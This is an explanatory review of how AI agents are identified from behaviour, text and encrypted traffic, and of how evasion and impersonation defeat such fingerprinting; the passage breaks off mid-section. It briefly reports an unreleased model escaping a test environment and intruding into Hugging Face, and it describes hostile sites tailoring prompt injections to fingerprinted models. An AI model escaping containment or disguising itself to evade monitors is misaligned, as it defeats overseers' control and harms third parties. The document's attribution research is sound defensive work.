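# Behavioral fingerprinting of AI agents and its limits against deliberate impersonation

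## What is being identified, and from what evidence

Behavioural fingerprinting of AI agents is the attempt to identify which AI system produced an action from how the system acted. An AI agent is a language model that uses surrounding software to carry out a task, such as buying a product or repairing a program. A trace is the record of what an observer saw the agent do, including times if the observer kept them. It can consist of network packets, mouse clicks, file edits or plain prose. Researchers collect traces from known agents and train a classifier on them to determine which known agent a new trace most resembles. The approach borrows from older work on telling bots from humans and recognising individual browsers. Most of its successes involve agents behaving normally. Different experiments are needed to test whether it still works when someone wants one agent mistaken for another.

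### One order, several answers

Comet, Perplexity's web browser, has an optional AI feature called the Assistant that can order products on Amazon for a shopper. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) describes the steps, drawing on a court opinion. The Assistant takes screenshots of the browser window and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return navigation instructions. The browser on the shopper's own computer requests the pages from Amazon, and Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's.

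An order placed by an AI agent could be attributed to the model, the harness, the product or the operator. The model is the trained network that read the screenshots and chose the next click. The harness is the software around the model that gives it context and tools and carries out its actions. A product packages a harness and access to a model under one brand, as does Comet, the product in Amazon's dispute. The operator is the person or organisation that runs the agent. With Comet, that role is split between the shopper, who gives the order, and Perplexity, whose servers supply the instructions.

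Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025, accusing it of failing to disclose when Comet was shopping for a real person, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026). A district court ordered the Comet Assistant off Amazon in March 2026, and the Ninth Circuit vacated that order on 4 August. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains that the federal anti-hacking statute punishes "whoever" accesses a computer without authorisation. The appeals judges held that the Assistant is a tool and that the user does the accessing. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court left its ruling in place in September. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes the judges as saying, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI."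 They left open whether Perplexity might be liable under other law, and their reasoning did not depend on which model chose the clicks.

A break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, shows that defenders can have some idea of an agent's harness without knowing its model or who runs it. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, attributed the intrusion to an autonomous AI agent system. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, quotes the company's description of an "agentic security-research harness—used LLM still not known". Five days after the disclosure, OpenAI announced that the agent was its own and that an unreleased model had broken out of a test environment and into Hugging Face. Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026), in *Who Owns This Agent?*, point out that the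 attribution came only when the two companies' investigations met; Hugging Face had no standard way to trace the attack traffic to OpenAI.

Experiments show that evidence about one layer can badly mislead about another. In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) had six models do the same web tasks through two different harnesses, and trained classifiers to name the model from its clicks, scrolls and pauses. When trained and tested on the same harness, the classifiers had macro-F1 scores of about 0.80 to 0.83 (on a scale from 0 to 1, explained in the worked example below). When tested on the other harness, they scored between 0.10 and 0.21, close to the 0.17 or so expected from blind guessing among six models. Training on both harnesses brought the scores back to between 0.74 and 0.81. A classifier therefore learns how a model behaves inside a particular harness,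 so a site owner who meets a new harness has to collect new samples.

*FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) sorted website visitors into humans and seven agent products, including Comet. A correct product label doesn't identify the model, since a company can change the model inside a product without renaming the product. Neither a product label nor a model label identifies the customer.

### Who can see what

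Someone on the network path, such as an internet provider, can see connections and the size, timing and destination of encrypted packets, but not the clicks or the page contents.

The website's operator sees more of the agent's behaviour. Each request arrives with an IP address and headers, and the operator can add a page script that logs the time of each click, scroll and keypress to the millisecond, as Lugoloobi and colleagues did. The operator does not see the agent's prompt, the text the model wrote before each click, or the calls to the model service.

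A customer who rents a model over the internet writes the prompts and reads the replies. Some services also return the probabilities of the words. The customer cannot inspect the model itself and so has to trust that it is the one the provider advertises.

*Who Is Behind the Harness?* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) considers the owner of a machine on which a coding agent runs. The owner can watch every tool call, file edit and test result, and can hold the harness's settings fixed, but the model runs behind a remote service that hides its internal routing. A provider, a reseller or a compromised router could replace the advertised model with a different one without any visible change on the owner's machine.

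Text can reveal a lot about which agent wrote it, even to a reader who has no record of times or tool calls. *AgenTag* (2026) covers coding agents' pull requests, or proposals to merge a change into a shared code base. The descriptions and commit messages identified the agent nearly as well as all the evidence combined, while the code was the weakest evidence.

Only the model's vendor has logs that tie each model call to an account, but the vendor does not see what the agent does in the world. Chocron and colleagues call this split the observability gap. They propose to close it by planting a "canary", such as an odd reference code in a support message, where the agent will read it. The vendor then searches a narrow time window of its logs for the canary. This can lead to the operator's account, which click data alone cannot do. The method does not work for agents whose operators run the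 model on their own hardware.

### Names, habits and planted marks

The user-agent string, a line of text in which visiting software identifies itself in a web request, is the simplest evidence of an agent's identity, but it is unreliable because the visitor writes it. Perplexity declined to use a string that would have let Amazon recognise and block the Assistant, according to Ropes & Gray. Even without deception, the string often fails to identify an agent. *FP-Agent* notes that many browsing agents drive an ordinary Chromium-based browser and send its generic string, and that those running on a user's computer also connect from a home address.

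The name a model gives itself is hardly better evidence. A provider can use a system instruction, text that the model receives before the customer's request, to tell it to hide or change its identity. Wang and colleagues did this when they tested LIDAR, their method for recognising the model inside a coding agent.

Besides an agent's stated name, three kinds of evidence can help identify it. A *fingerprint* is a pattern that nobody planted and that helps tell agents or models apart. For example, GitHub's Copilot opens its pull requests with a commit labelled "Initial plan", which *AgenTag* classes as a habit of its workflow. A *watermark* is a pattern that an owner plants with a secret key in order to detect it later. A cryptographic *signature* is a code that the holder of a private key attaches to a message and that others can check with the matching public key. Some agents now sign their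 web requests this way. A valid signature shows that someone with the key signed the message, but not which model chose the agent's actions.

### Counting right and wrong answers

Fingerprinting starts with enrolment, the collection of labelled samples from a known agent or model as a reference. For LIDAR, Wang and colleagues enrolled each model separately in each harness, using fifteen samples that each contained six short coding runs. All later identifications depend on those labels, so the samples have to come from a source the examiner already trusts.

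In closed-set identification the classifier must choose among the enrolled candidates, on the assumption that the true source is one of them. Open-set identification allows a further answer, "unknown". Consider an invented classifier with two enrolled agents, A and B, and 300 test traces, a third of them from agents it has never met:

| True source | Labelled A | Labelled B | Labelled unknown |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
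| Agent A | 80 | 5 | 15 |
| Agent B | 10 | 70 | 20 |
| Agents not enrolled | 30 | 5 | 65 |

The classifier finds 80 of A's 100 traces, so its *recall* for A is 0.80. It hands out the label A 120 times and is right 80 times, so its *precision* is 0.67. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

This gives 0.73 for A and, by the same calculation, 0.78 for B. Macro-F1 is the unweighted average over the classes, which is 0.75 for the two enrolled agents.

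False acceptance means accepting a trace as coming from an agent that did not produce it. The classifier accepts 35 of the 100 outsiders' traces as either A or B, a rate of 35%. For A alone, it accepts 40 of the 200 traces that came from elsewhere, or 20%. Now delete the bottom row. A's F1 rises to 0.84 although the classifier is exactly the same, which is why a good closed-set score says little about strangers. (How far one can trust a label of A also depends on how common A is among the visitors.)

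A model that is easy to identify when enrolled can be hard to flag as unknown when it is not. In the main experiment of Lugoloobi and colleagues, which used fourteen models and one harness, Seed-2.0-Lite was the easiest model to identify on one set of Wikipedia questions, with an F1 of 0.96. When the researchers left it out of enrolment, the classifier did slightly worse than chance at flagging it as unknown. Its behaviour was apparently consistent enough to learn, but close enough to that of some enrolled model to be mistaken for it. Identification also became harder with more candidates. On the same questions, macro-F1 fell from 0.97 with two candidates to 0.78 with fourteen.

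LIDAR's results show a trade-off between recognizing enrolled models and rejecting outsiders. With 24 enrolled models and no outsiders, it named the right model in 91% to 99% of cases, depending on the harness. For the open-set test, Wang and colleagues enrolled only sixteen models and reserved four others as outsiders for the final trial. In the OpenCode harness, LIDAR accepted and correctly named 75.8% of the samples from enrolled models and wrongly accepted 15% of those from outsiders. With the calibration data divided differently, false acceptance averaged 2.5% across harnesses and correct acceptance about 59%. The better setting depends on how much harm each kind of error does. A wrong accusation against a vendor probably does more harm than a missed match in a traffic report.

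### Variation, evasion and impersonation

An agent can behave differently from its enrolled fingerprint when the task, site or harness changes, even if nobody is trying to disguise it. Lugoloobi and colleagues found that macro-F1 on one set of Wikipedia questions dropped from 0.75 to 0.41 because the training traces came from a different set. Measuring this ordinary variation requires running the same agent repeatedly under changed conditions and counting how often the classifier still recognises it.

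Evasion means deliberately changing behaviour to avoid being recognised. The same researchers gave four models a fixed browsing procedure: run one short search, take the results in order, and make no needless return visits. The classifier's macro-F1 fell from 0.92 to 0.44, but rose to 0.96 after they retrained it on traces made under the new procedure. A test of evasion therefore needs at least two classifiers, one trained without examples of the disguise and one trained with them. It should also record how much the disguise slows the agent and how many tasks it leaves unfinished.

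Impersonation means changing behaviour to be taken for a particular other agent or model. Its success is measured by how often the classifier accepts the imitator as its chosen target. An "unknown" result therefore counts as a failed impersonation, even though it would be enough for an agent that was only trying to avoid identification. A drop in F1 does not measure impersonation, because the fall to 0.44 shows that the classifier made many mistakes but not whether they were spread across the other models or concentrated on one.

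Suppose an outsider now studies A and copies its pauses and clicks, and the invented classifier accepts 60 of 100 such traces as A. That rate should be compared with the 30 in 100 that ordinary outsiders reached without trying. Pooling the imitator with everyone else would give a false acceptance rate for A of 33%, which would hide the imitator's higher rate. Suppose also that only 15 of the 60 accepted runs complete the order, because A's rhythm and routes do not suit the imitator's model. The imitator then both passes as A and completes the order in 15 of 100 runs, so reporting either 60% or 33% as its success rate would be misleading.

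Wang and colleagues call for future work on LIDAR to take both of these measurements, false acceptance of the target and task performance. They tested LIDAR by altering what the model said about its identity and rewording its final answers. LIDAR performed well under these changes, but they state that such tests "do not establish resistance to targeted behavioral imitation". The same caution applies to much of the evidence on how robust fingerprinting is.

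### Who wants to know

Site owners want to control access, keep attackers out, count human visitors correctly and, in some newer schemes, charge AI systems for each page. Knowing which product is visiting is enough for much of this.

Customers of model services want to know whether they are getting the model they pay for. A mismatch does not necessarily mean they have been cheated. Wang and colleagues call a mismatch a downgrade only when a contract, a product tier or another independent ordering ranks the substitute lower, and they do not accept a lower price as proof.

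Investigators usually need to identify the operator. Chocron and colleagues list what a vendor could do once it knows the account: warn the operator, restrict or stop the agent, preserve evidence, and answer a lawful request. A fingerprint that points to a model may suggest which vendor to ask, but thousands of customers may be using that model at once.

A hostile site can use the same knowledge. Language models differ in which prompt injections (instructions hidden in a page) can hijack them. Lugoloobi and colleagues warn that a site that recognises the model can choose an attack known to work on it, instead of trying many and risking notice. The site could also serve pages that provoke long reasoning that the user pays for, or turn away one company's models for competitive reasons. The visiting agent gets no direct sign that the site is fingerprinting it. Because the site can show the harmful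 page only to the matching model, an auditor who checks the site with a different model may find nothing wrong.

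## What statistics says about telling agents apart and copying them

Suppose a site owner has the trace of one session, which came from either agent A or another agent made to act like A. Neither agent behaves the same way every time, so each has some probability of leaving any given trace. Call A's probability distribution over traces P and the imitator's Q. Identifying the agent means deciding whether the trace came from P or Q. There is a statistical limit on how well any classifier can do this.

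### The distance between two agents

The *total variation distance* between P and Q, or TV, is the largest gap between the probabilities that P and Q give to any one set of traces. It is 0 if the two agents behave exactly alike, and 1 if they never leave the same trace. With a finite list of possible traces x, it is half the sum of the differences:

TV = ½ × Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|

A test accepts some set of traces as A's and rejects the rest. It can falsely accept an imitator's trace or falsely reject one of A's. The false rejection rate is 1 minus the probability that the test accepts A's trace, and the false acceptance rate is the probability that it accepts the imitator's. These two acceptance probabilities differ by at most TV, so the error rates sum to at least 1 − TV. The test that reaches this minimum accepts a trace whenever it is more probable under P than under Q. If A and the imitator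 are equally likely beforehand, the average error rate is half the sum. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, derives this limit for AI-written text and stresses that the overlap is a property of the evidence, so a better algorithm can get closer to the limit but cannot pass it.

In an invented example, A's next action is a click half the time and a scroll half the time, while a crude imitator clicks 20% of the time and scrolls 80%. The total variation distance (TV) between them is 0.3. If the observer sees only one action, the best rule is to accept the agent as A if it clicks and reject it if it scrolls. This rule rejects A half the time and accepts the imitator 20% of the time, so the two error rates add up to 0.7. Accepting everyone gives a total of 1, so seeing one action helps a little.

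### Watching for longer

The TV for fifty actions does not follow from the TV for one. A related quantity is easier to work with. The *Bhattacharyya coefficient*, r, measures overlap:

r = Σ √(P(x) × Q(x))

It is 1 for identical distributions and 0 for distributions with nothing in common. (Its complement, 1 − r, is the squared Hellinger distance, as *One-Bit Distributed Mean Estimation with Unknown Variance* (2025) shows.) If the actions are independent, the overlap of n actions is simply rⁿ. Avital, Kontorovich and colleagues (2026), in *Total Variation Distance between Product Distributions*, give bounds on TV that put the summed error of the best test between two values:

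1 − √(1 − r²ⁿ) ≤ summed error ≤ rⁿ

For the crude imitator, r is about 0.95. Since 0.95⁵⁰ is about 0.08, the summed error after fifty actions is at most about 0.08. If the imitator improves until it clicks 45.5% of the time, r rises to 0.999, and the summed error after fifty actions is still at least 0.69. The observer then needs far more actions to tell the two agents apart. After 2,000 actions, the summed error is at most 0.14.

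The waiting time grows roughly as 1/(1 − r). Raising r from 0.95 to 0.999 cuts 1 − r by a factor of fifty, so the observer has to watch about fifty times as long for the same confidence. *The Sample Complexity of Simple Binary Hypothesis Testing* (Pensia, Jog and Loh, 2024) describes the Hellinger result behind this scaling, which holds up to constant factors, and extends it to unequal priors and error rates.

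Two copies with the same r can still differ in how soon they can be detected. The table adds a third imitator, which copies A perfectly except that one action in 500 is something A never does. The errors shown are for the best possible test.

| Imitator | r per action | Summed error, 50 actions | Summed error, 2,000 actions |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Clicks 20% of the time | 0.95 | 0.02 | almost 0 |
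| Clicks 45.5% of the time | 0.999 | 0.75 | 0.04 |
| Perfect but for one action in 500 | 0.999 | 0.90 | 0.02 |

The rare slip is harder to catch in a short session, because it usually hasn't happened yet, and easier to catch in a long one. Avital and colleagues prove more generally that when the observer can do only slightly better than guessing, Hellinger distance alone does not determine how much evidence the observer needs.

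### Where the assumptions fail

These calculations assume that actions are independent and that the observer knows P and Q. Real agents break both assumptions.

An agent's actions depend on one another, because it chooses each click after reading the page that its last click opened. If one early decision settles the next twenty actions, those twenty carry little more information than one. But dependence can also help the observer. Suppose A strictly alternates clicks and scrolls, and the imitator picks between them at random with equal probability. Their frequencies match, so r for a single action is 1, yet the observer can spot the imitator from the order within a few steps. The limit of 1 − TV still holds if P and Q describe whole traces, but the shortcut of multiplying r across single actions fails.

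The observer knows P only from the samples collected at enrolment, and P changes over time. Lugoloobi and colleagues' classifiers, described above, fell to near chance when the harness changed. The observer usually knows even less about Q, since few site owners have labelled traces of an impostor.

*AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (Garland, 2026) uses student essays to show how a varying P limits detection. A university doesn't know how each student writes, so its detector has to avoid flagging any distribution in a whole family. If no student may face more than a 1% risk of false accusation, and the most AI-like student's writing is at a TV of 0.05 from the AI's, the detector can catch at most 6% of AI-written essays (0.01 + 0.05). The same inequality applies to agents. If a site must recognise A in every harness and on every task, an impostor needs to resemble A in only one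 of those settings.

Garland also explains why it is hard to show that a copy is close. If a classifier has accuracy a on a balanced set of samples, TV is at least 2a − 1, so 90% accuracy means a TV of at least 0.8. But if a classifier does no better than chance, the copy may still be poor, because a better classifier might tell it from the original.

### The dispute over AI-written text

Researchers have already used these quantities to argue about whether AI-written text can be reliably told apart from human writing. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) takes the pessimistic side. It gives an upper bound on a detector's AUROC, the probability that the detector scores a random AI text as more AI-like than a random human one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect detection gives 1.

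AUROC ≤ ½ + TV − TV²/2

The share of AI texts a detector flags can exceed the share of human texts it flags by at most TV. The formula gives the area under the ROC curve of a detector that always reaches this limit. At a TV of 0.2, the best possible AUROC is 0.68. A plagiarism checker can flag 90% of AI texts and 1% of human ones only if TV is at least 0.89.

Sadasivan and colleagues expected TV to shrink as models improve, and they offered two experiments as evidence. In one, they trained small neural networks on artificial three-token texts, for which they could calculate TV exactly, and larger networks came closer to the source. In the other, they sorted the vocabulary into five classes and compared GPT-2's output with web text, and the estimated TV fell as the model grew. This is fairly thin evidence about real prose, because reducing every word to one of five classes discards most of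 what a detector could use. The theorem doesn't depend on these experiments, since it holds for any two distributions. The paper's examples include a model that an adversary has trained to mimic particular people.

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, accepted the bound but objected to judging one text at a time. Someone investigating a suspected bot on Twitter can read hundreds of its posts. If the two distributions differ at all, the TV between collections of n independent samples approaches 1 as n grows. Chakraborty and colleagues put the number of samples needed on the order of 1/δ², where δ is the TV for one sample. This is better read as an upper bound on the number needed, up to a constant. The imitator with the rare slip has a δ of only 0.002, so 1/δ² is 250,000 actions, but 2,000 are plenty.

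The experiments also found that more text improves detection. With simple word-count features, a classifier's AUROC rose from 73% to 97% when it judged two samples together instead of one. Paraphrasing the AI text reduced a detector's performance by about 15%, but longer texts still helped. The text came from GPT-2, GPT-3.5 and Llama models, all now old, so the trend matters more than the percentages.

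Schnell sees no contradiction between the two results, and the formulas support this. Sadasivan and colleagues examine what happens as r rises towards 1, while Chakraborty and colleagues examine what happens as n grows. For agents, the practical question is how large n can get. If placing an order takes fifty actions, an observer needs forty orders to collect 2,000 actions. The observer can pool those orders only if something other than behaviour, such as an account, shows that they came from one source.

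An observer who cannot watch an agent for longer may be able to draw out more revealing behavior. Schnell contrasts a finished essay with Turing's imitation game, in which the questioner picks each question based on earlier answers. Choosing questions well can increase the TV between the possible respondents. A website can do some of this because it decides what its visitors encounter. A watermark also increases the TV, by altering the output itself.

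### How error falls with the length of a text

Words in a text depend on the words before them, so results for independent samples do not apply directly. Chakraborty and colleagues allow for some dependence by adding a term to their sample count. In *A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution*, Radvand, Duenyas and Tewari (2025) let each token (a word or piece of a word) depend on all the tokens before it.

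The test checks whether a known model A wrote a given text. At each position, A assigns a probability to the token that actually comes next, and the negative logarithm of that probability is the token's surprise. The test averages this surprise over the text and compares it with the average expected if A had chosen the token at each position. If the two averages differ by no more than a tolerance t, the test attributes the text to A.

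The proof handles the dependence between tokens by using only the difference between actual and expected surprise. When A wrote the text, that difference averages zero at every position, whatever came before. The differences therefore tend to cancel, and a large average gap becomes exponentially unlikely as the text grows. Radvand and colleagues prove that both error rates fall exponentially with length. They also show that for some pairs of models no test can make the errors fall faster than exponentially. If tokens are independent, the two error rates add up to at least ½e^(−ND), where N is the number of tokens and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, another measure of how far apart two distributions are. With D at 0.001 and 300 tokens, this minimum is 0.37.

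The assumption that matters for impersonation is in the guarantee against false acceptance, which requires the other source's expected surprise, as scored by A, to differ from A's own by a fixed margin, with t less than half that margin. A writer who matches A on this average falls outside the guarantee, even if the text differs from A's in many other ways. The guarantee against missing A's own texts requires no assumption about the other source. The paper leaves provable guarantees under attack to future work.

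The bounds are also very loose. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a tolerance of 1, the paper's formula guarantees a miss rate below 5% only after about 29,000 tokens. In practice, far fewer tokens were enough. The researchers had Llama 2, Llama 3, Falcon and Qwen continue news and Wikipedia passages for 300 tokens, then used the candidates' probabilities to pick the author. The false acceptance rate never exceeded 2%. The miss rate was at most 4% except for Llama 3, where the test missed 14% of the news texts and 10% of the Wikipedia ones. The researchers attribute this to the presence of Llama 2, which is from the same family.

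The researchers also tested whether they could tell AI text from human writing, with the false-positive rate held to 1%. The test detected 90% to 100% of AI-written news and stories, and 72% to 96% of Wikipedia-style passages, where facts leave less room for variation. In most cases, 30 to 150 tokens were enough to come within two percentage points of the 150-token result. When the researchers had no access to the model that wrote the text and scored it with a small substitute model, the test detected 82.5% of AI texts at a 5% false-positive rate. Replacing words with synonyms cut that to 48.6%. These edits test evasion, but no writer in any of the experiments tried to pass as model A.

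### What an accepted session is worth

An error rate measures how often a test is wrong when the source of a session is known. A site owner doesn't know the source, and wants to know how likely it is that a session the test accepted as agent A's came from A. That probability depends on how common A is.

If 1% of sessions come from A, and the test accepts 95% of A's sessions and 5% of everyone else's, then out of 10,000 sessions it accepts 95 of A's 100 and 495 of the other 9,900. The probability that an accepted session is A's is therefore 95/590, or about 16%. Schnell works through the same numbers for AI-written essays and adds that if half the essays came from AI, a flagged essay would have a 95% probability of being AI-written, with the same detector.

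The *likelihood ratio* measures the strength of the evidence separately from the base rate. It is the rate at which the test accepts A divided by the rate at which it accepts the alternative. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives the odds after the test accepts. Here the ratio is 0.95/0.05, or 19, so prior odds of 1 to 99 become 19 to 99, which is the same 16% probability as before.

Now suppose the alternative is an impostor that passes 60% of the time. The likelihood ratio for a pass drops to 0.95/0.60, or about 1.6. If A and the impostor were equally likely before the test, a pass raises the probability of A only to 61%. The 5% error rate doesn't help here because it applies only to ordinary visitors. A failed test is much more informative. A fails 5% of the time and the impostor 40%, so a failure moves even odds to eight to one against A.

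Repeating the test may not make up for this weakness, because the sessions probably aren't independent trials. An impostor that passes by copying the one habit the test relies on will pass later sessions for the same reason. If the sessions were independent, ten acceptances in a row would favour A by about a hundred to one.

### Why impersonation asks for more than evasion

To avoid recognition, an agent has to depart from its enrolled pattern. Almost any change will do, such as slowing down, taking odd routes or acting at random. But an observer can enrol the new pattern too, as Lugoloobi and colleagues did. To evade an observer who knows the disguise, the agent has to resemble other agents, though it can pick whichever are easiest to imitate.

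An impersonator must come close to one particular distribution P, including the parts that don't suit its own model or task. If it does, no test can reliably reject it without also rejecting many of A's sessions. For example, at a total variation (TV) distance of 0.05 between their distributions over whole traces, any test that accepts 95% of A's sessions accepts at least 90% of the impersonator's.

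An impostor may need much less than that to pass a particular test, though. Most tests reduce a trace to a few features, which can never increase TV, so a copy may be far from A overall and still match it on everything the test measures. Schnell describes a 2023 experiment by Weixin Liang and colleagues in which seven detectors flagged an average of 61.3% of 91 English essays by non-native writers as AI-generated. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the essays' vocabulary, the rate fell to 11.6%. The detectors relied partly on how predictable the words were, so AI editing made the essays look more human.

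How closely an impostor can copy A also depends on how much of A's behaviour it has seen. *On the Indistinguishability of Human v/s AI Generated Text* (2026) bounds the distance that remains between AI and human text after a program repeatedly rewrites the AI text towards a sample of human text. One part of the bound shrinks with every round of rewriting. Another part is unaffected by further rewriting, and halving it takes four times as many human samples. This second part also grows with the number of possible texts, which makes the bound nearly useless for long prose. If an agent chooses among only a dozen kinds of action and anyone can collect its traces by running it, an impostor should need much less data to roughly copy how often it makes each choice.

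## Network traffic and connection data

An agent has to open network connections before it can read or click anything, and encryption hides only the contents of those connections. Researchers have tried to identify the application or model in use from traffic between the user and the AI service. MARK, an experiment on the website's side, tested whether the visiting agent could be recognised.

### What encryption leaves visible

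Most web traffic uses TLS, which encrypts a message's contents but barely changes its length. *Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025) gives the encrypted size as the original size plus a small constant. An observer on the network path can therefore still identify bursts (runs of consecutive packets in one direction), their sizes and the gaps between them.

Chatbots usually stream their answers, sending each token as the model produces it. If each token travels in its own packet, longer words make bigger packets, so the packet sizes reveal the sequence of word lengths. If the service groups several tokens into one packet, the observer learns only their combined length, according to *NetEcho* (2025).

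Each connection opens with a message called the ClientHello, in which the visiting software lists the encryption methods it supports, in order of preference. This message normally travels before encryption starts, so both the website and a network observer can read it. Tools such as JA3 and JA4 condense it into a short code that identifies the type of software.

The request headers are encrypted in transit, so the website can read them but the internet provider can't. They include the user-agent string, the visitor's preferred languages, and the "Sec-Fetch" fields, which indicate whether the request is for a page, an image or a script, and why it was made. A careless change to one header may contradict the others.

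### Recognising an application by its tools

*Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) presents AgentPrint, a classifier that identifies which agent someone is using from encrypted traffic that an eavesdropper can record but can't alter or decrypt. The "agents" are GPTs, customised versions of ChatGPT that anyone can make by adding instructions, files and tools. They all run on OpenAI's service behind the same web page, so a correct label reveals that someone is using a diagram maker, for example, but not which model is behind it.

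The tools an agent uses shape its network traffic. One diagram-making tool wrote a layout as text and sent it to an outside service in a single call. Traffic then went quiet while the slow service worked, and the browser made several more requests at the end. A literature-search tool got its results quickly and immediately began streaming a long summary. Image generation produced a pause followed by a large burst, while plain conversation produced a fairly even flow.

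AgentPrint divides each traffic recording into 1,800 equal time windows, counts the packets and bytes in each direction in every window, and trains a neural network on the counts. The researchers collected 7,311 recordings of 50 popular GPTs, using prompts designed to trigger each one's special functions. In the closed-set test, macro-F1 was 0.824 using only the traffic with the AI service and 0.866 using everything the browser fetched during the conversation, including material from outside sites. The open-set test added GPTs that the eavesdropper was not monitoring, and the scores fell slightly to 0.812 and 0.848.

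That small drop is weak evidence that the classifier handles outsiders well, because they supplied just 428 recordings and a macro average over some fifty classes barely reflects how it treats them. A real eavesdropper would encounter far more outsiders, since by the paper's figures for the second half of 2024, the 50 monitored GPTs accounted for only roughly 48 million of about 172 million conversations.

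Zhang and colleagues also chose GPTs that were likely to be recognisable. They left out GPTs that used no tools and removed duplicates, counting GPTs built on the same outside service as duplicates. Most of the remaining errors came from the classifier confusing GPTs that produce plain text with one another. This suggests that AgentPrint largely recognises tools. A new GPT built on the same outside service as an existing one would probably produce much the same traffic, but the test excluded such cases.

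The task also affects the traffic. Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, ran teams of two to five agents on ten kinds of task, and every agent used the same small Llama model. A classifier identified the kind of task from encrypted traffic alone about 85% of the time. Some teams worked through a central planner, while in others the members communicated directly. When the researchers trained the classifier on one arrangement and tested it on the other, accuracy fell from 83% to 52%. To recognise an agent, an observer therefore has to separate the agent's own traffic pattern from the effects of its task and team.

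### Recognising a model by its rhythm

The time a model takes to compute each token depends on its size and design. In *LLMs Have Rhythm*, Alhazbi, Hussain and colleagues (2025) measured the gaps between tokens for 16 small open models on the same graphics card. The average gap ranged from about 3 milliseconds for a Llama model with one billion parameters to about 10 for a Gemma model with nine billion. On the computer's CPU, the gaps grew to between 20 and 140 milliseconds, so changing the hardware affected them more than changing the model. The researchers propose recalibrating the classifier whenever the hardware changes, but a customer of a remote service cannot directly tell when that happens.

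Alhazbi and colleagues then trained a classifier on traffic from ten commercial models made by OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral. Its weighted F1 (an average in which common classes count for more) was 0.85 on data from a different day, 0.74 on a different network and 0.71 through a VPN, which routes traffic via another server. Those models are long out of date, but newer ones would probably show a similar decline, because every network adds its own delays.

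Pouryousef and colleagues got much higher scores under easier conditions. They ran ten open models on their own server and sent each of sixty prompts to every model 100 times. All tests were closed-set. On prompts it had not seen, the classifier named the right model 96% of the time. It reached 94% using burst statistics alone and 67% using timing alone. With twenty candidate models, accuracy was still 92%.

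Part of this success may have little to do with how the models generate text. The size of the smallest burst in a reply hardly varied for any one model, but the ten models had eight different sizes among them. Pouryousef and colleagues suggest that message endings or metadata from the serving software may be responsible. The length of a model's name could also have this effect if the server included the name in every message. A provider could easily hide such a clue with padding, or copy it.

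Ordinary variation also lowered accuracy. Adding instructions around the prompts cut it from 93% to 70%, and changing the temperature, which controls how random the output is, cut it to between 75% and 89%. The classifier had been trained on one fixed configuration. Training on varied prompts might recover much of the loss, as retraining did for the browsing classifiers of Lugoloobi and colleagues.

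Alhazbi and colleagues consider a dishonest relay that sells access to someone else's model as its own. They assume the relay can't disguise the model's timing, because random delays would make the service worse and arouse suspicion. But it is doubtful that a slower stream would be so conspicuous. McDonald and Bar Or estimate that Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash sent about 55 tokens at a time, so a commercial service can evidently stream in large batches.

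A relay can also delay tokens for any length of time, but it can't send one before the model has produced it. A cheating provider could therefore substitute a small, fast model for a large, slow one and match the larger model's pace, and this is the substitution it would most want to hide. Imitating a faster model would be much harder. Neither team tested either kind of imitation.

### Padding, batching and decoy packets

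McDonald and Bar Or tested three defences against a different attack, in which an eavesdropper guesses from encrypted traffic whether a user has asked about money laundering. They scored the attack by the area under the precision–recall curve, which measures how precise the guesses remain as the eavesdropper tries to catch more of the targets. A perfect attack scores 100%, and random guessing scored about 50% on their data. The table gives their results for GPT-4o mini, which they chose because it was highly vulnerable and hard to protect.

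| Defence | Attack score before | Attack score after | Cost |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Random padding added to each message | 97.5% | 92.9% | Extra bytes, not measured |
| Sending tokens in batches of five | 98.2% | 94.8% | Text arrives in lumps, not measured |
| Decoy packets at random moments | 98.1% | 93.3% | Typically 2–3 times the traffic |

Results for other models varied widely. Decoys cut the score of an attack based on packet sizes from 90% to 72% for Grok 3 mini, but made no useful difference for Gemini 1.5 Flash. In simulations, sending tokens in batches of five or more removed most of the risk for most models. However, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models already sent between four and five tokens at a time, and the attack on them still scored 99%. OpenAI and Microsoft have since added random padding to their streams. McDonald and Bar Or judge that the attack, though still partly effective after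 padding, is probably no longer a practical risk with current techniques.

These figures don't apply directly to recognising models or agents. Pouryousef and colleagues discuss padding and batching but did not test them. Their results suggest that padding alone would still leave an observer with a good deal of useful information, since the gaps between packets would remain. Batching a few tokens also does little to hide the long pause while an outside service generates an image. Sending equal-sized packets at a constant rate would protect much better, but it would use considerably more bandwidth and add considerable delay.

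The table gives the costs of evasion only. Matching a particular model's traffic pattern, including the bursts, could cost much more or much less.

### Six web agents on one test site

Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Agent Are You?*, studied fingerprinting from the website operator's position. Their system, MARK, recorded the timing of requests, the TLS handshake, the HTTP headers and the visitor's behaviour on the page. They built a seven-page site with a delayed confirmation and a button that appears only when the mouse hovers over a panel. Each agent got the same instructions and visited the site 30 times.

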